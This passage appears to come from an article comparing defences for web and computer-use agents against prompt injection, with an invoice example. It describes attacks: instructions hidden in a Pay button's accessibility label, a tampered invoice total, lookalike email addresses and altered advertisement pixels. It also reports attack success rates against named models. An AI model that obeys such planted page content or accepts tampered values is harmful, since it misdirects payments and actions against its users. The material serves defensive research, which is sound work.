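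In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the planner a documented set of functions for each website instead of access to the live page. Their agent, Baya, writes a program that calls those functions. The researchers had to prepare the functions by hand, and used browser automation where the site's own programming interface had gaps.

In Seip and colleagues' SA-CUA, the planner's screen starts completely masked. Before the run, a language model proposes fixed rules from the page's structure, with the text removed. During the run, ordinary code applies the rules to the accessibility tree and uncovers the parts of the screen that only the site's operator can change. A reviewer with the tree and the rules can therefore recompute what the planner was allowed to see.

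The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks each system completed, next to an ordinary agent on the same tasks. The test sets differ, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| System | What the planner receives | Isolated agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL-CUA | The user's request | 13.2 | 55.1 |
| Secure-CUA | The screen, with untrusted areas covered | 53.6 | 55.1 |
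| SA-CUA, with Qwen3.8-27B | The parts of the screen that fixed rules uncover | 50.5 | 90.9 |
| Baya | Descriptions of the website's functions | 77.8 | 55.1 |

CaMeL-CUA's low score may be partly due to its planning model, GPT-5, which is older than the models in the agents it was compared with. The ordinary agent compared with Baya worked only through the browser. Another agent that, like Baya, had programming interfaces completed 66.7 per cent of tasks, so about half of Baya's lead may come from better access to the websites.

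These results show that isolation need not reduce an agent's ability much if the planner knows enough about the page, but it does slow the agent down. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the ordinary agent, and Baya averaged 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for the browser agent.

All these systems depend on someone separating trusted from untrusted content correctly. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, and their security argument assumes the rules cover everything an attacker controls. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) proposes that website owners mark untrusted elements. When Seip and colleagues had language models do that marking instead, 37 to 44 per cent of untrusted free text stayed visible. SA-CUA's rules left none visible in 160 test captures, but also hid 62 to 77 per cent of the trusted items, depending on the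 model that proposed the rules.

Isolation doesn't suit tasks whose necessary steps exist only in the untrusted text, such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks". Chow and colleagues exclude such tasks, and SA-CUA returns them to the user for a more precise request.

Companies may still need isolation even though models are getting better at resisting attacks. Seip and colleagues ran ten difficult attacks against Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's ordinary computer-use service, and the model resisted all ten while completing every task. Two of the same attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Even for Opus 5, ten failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent, and an attacker can keep trying.

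### Checking a value against something the page can't change

SA-CUA also addresses false readings. Before the planner can use a value from an untrusted area in an important action, a component that has never received that value uses trusted sources to work out what it should be. Ordinary code then compares the two. If the company's supplier records are the trusted source for an account number, an attacker who changes the number on the page can block the payment but can't get a different number accepted.

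Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 78 tasks in which the attacker replaced a value with another of the same type, such as a colleague's email address with a lookalike. With Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary agent accepted the false value at least once in three runs on 43.6 per cent of tasks. SA-CUA never did, and it completed nearly as many tasks as the ordinary agent (50.9 per cent, against 53.4 per cent).

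The company could use the purchase order as the trusted source for the total. This check would catch a false total of 12,500 euros, but it would also reject a legitimate invoice that adds a delivery charge. Some values have no independent source, which is one reason SA-CUA completed far fewer ordinary tasks than the unprotected agent.

### What each design would stop on invoice 2041

An attacker could hide an instruction in the Pay button's description, change the total on the page, or alter the pixels of an advertisement beside the invoice.

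| Design | Hidden instruction | False total | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fallback | Passes it on with the tree | Passes it on | Avoids it only while the model receives no screenshot |
| Agreement check | Catches it if the check covers accessibility labels | Catches it only if the two readings differ | May catch it if a second model reads the image differently |
| Isolation | Prevents it from adding steps | Accepts it, unless code compares it with a trusted source | Prevents new steps, but the image may still mislead the reading model |

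An agreement check is better at catching the company's own mistakes than at catching a false total that appears everywhere on the page. If a faulty rule converts "1.250,00" to 1.25 and a model reads the screenshot as 1250, comparing the two numbers exposes the fault. The harness has to compare the numbers after conversion, because the original text is "1.250,00" in both the tree and the screenshot and would match.

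Secure-CUA would cover the altered advertisement before locating the Pay button. But if the program queries the isolated reading model about the advertisement itself, the model still receives the altered pixels and may return a wrong answer.

### What the reviewer gains

A reviewer can use Tactile's source labels to decide whether to rerun the extraction of a total or check it against the image. The trace is less helpful for understanding why the harness stopped using the tree. Liu and colleagues suggest that future versions record why structured evidence was insufficient.

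Isolation adds a record of what the agent was permitted to do. The company can inspect a complete program before the run and compare it with the agent's actions afterwards. In the example above, the stored answer of 1.25 explains why the program skipped the manager's approval, but not why the reading model gave that answer.

Code can record the model's reading in more detail, though the reading is still not deterministic. *RVLM* (Mayumu, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system in which a model writes Python code that crops or enhances a scan, asks a vision-language model about the result and stores the answer. An invoice agent could do the same with the area around the total, so that a reviewer could see the exact crop, the question and the reply.

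Mayumu and colleagues state that anyone with the same model weights, inputs and program state can replay a run exactly. The cropping and arithmetic are easy to repeat, but the descriptions came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model whose weights a reviewer can't obtain. Only 10 of the 16 test runs finished. All nine completed runs on one brain scan reported the mass, and seven suggested it was attached to the brain's outer membrane. In a chest X-ray, the system reported abnormalities in both lungs, which the radiologist had found clear, and logged that reading in as much detail as it would a correct one.

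### When the sources disagree

When an extractor and a model both read a page, their readings can disagree, and the reviewer has to work out why. Suppose the extractor reads a total of 1.250,00 from the tree and the model reads 1.150,00 from the screenshot. The supplier may have corrected the page between the two captures, the model may have misread a digit, or someone may have tampered with the page. To tell which happened, the reviewer needs both captures with their times, both readings, and the rule the harness used to choose between them.

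When two readings disagree, a fixed order of priority makes it predictable which one the agent will use. In *Coati*, for example, character recognition can add missing text but never overwrites text from the model's reading. If the harness logs only the chosen figure, the reviewer won't know there was a conflict. Adding a third reading and taking a vote is risky, because two of the three may come from the same outdated screenshot. The purchase order is a better third source, since nobody can change it by changing the page.

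The harness can also refer a decision to a person. When one of Foerster and colleagues' checks detects a possible attack, the run halts and the user receives the trace. If harmless mismatches affected 2 per cent of 10,000 invoices, the company's staff would have to settle 200 of them. Seip and colleagues warn that people who face repeated security prompts start to approve them without looking. The record of a disputed payment should therefore include what the clerk saw and how long the decision took, because an approval one second after the warning is weak evidence that anyone compared the two totals.
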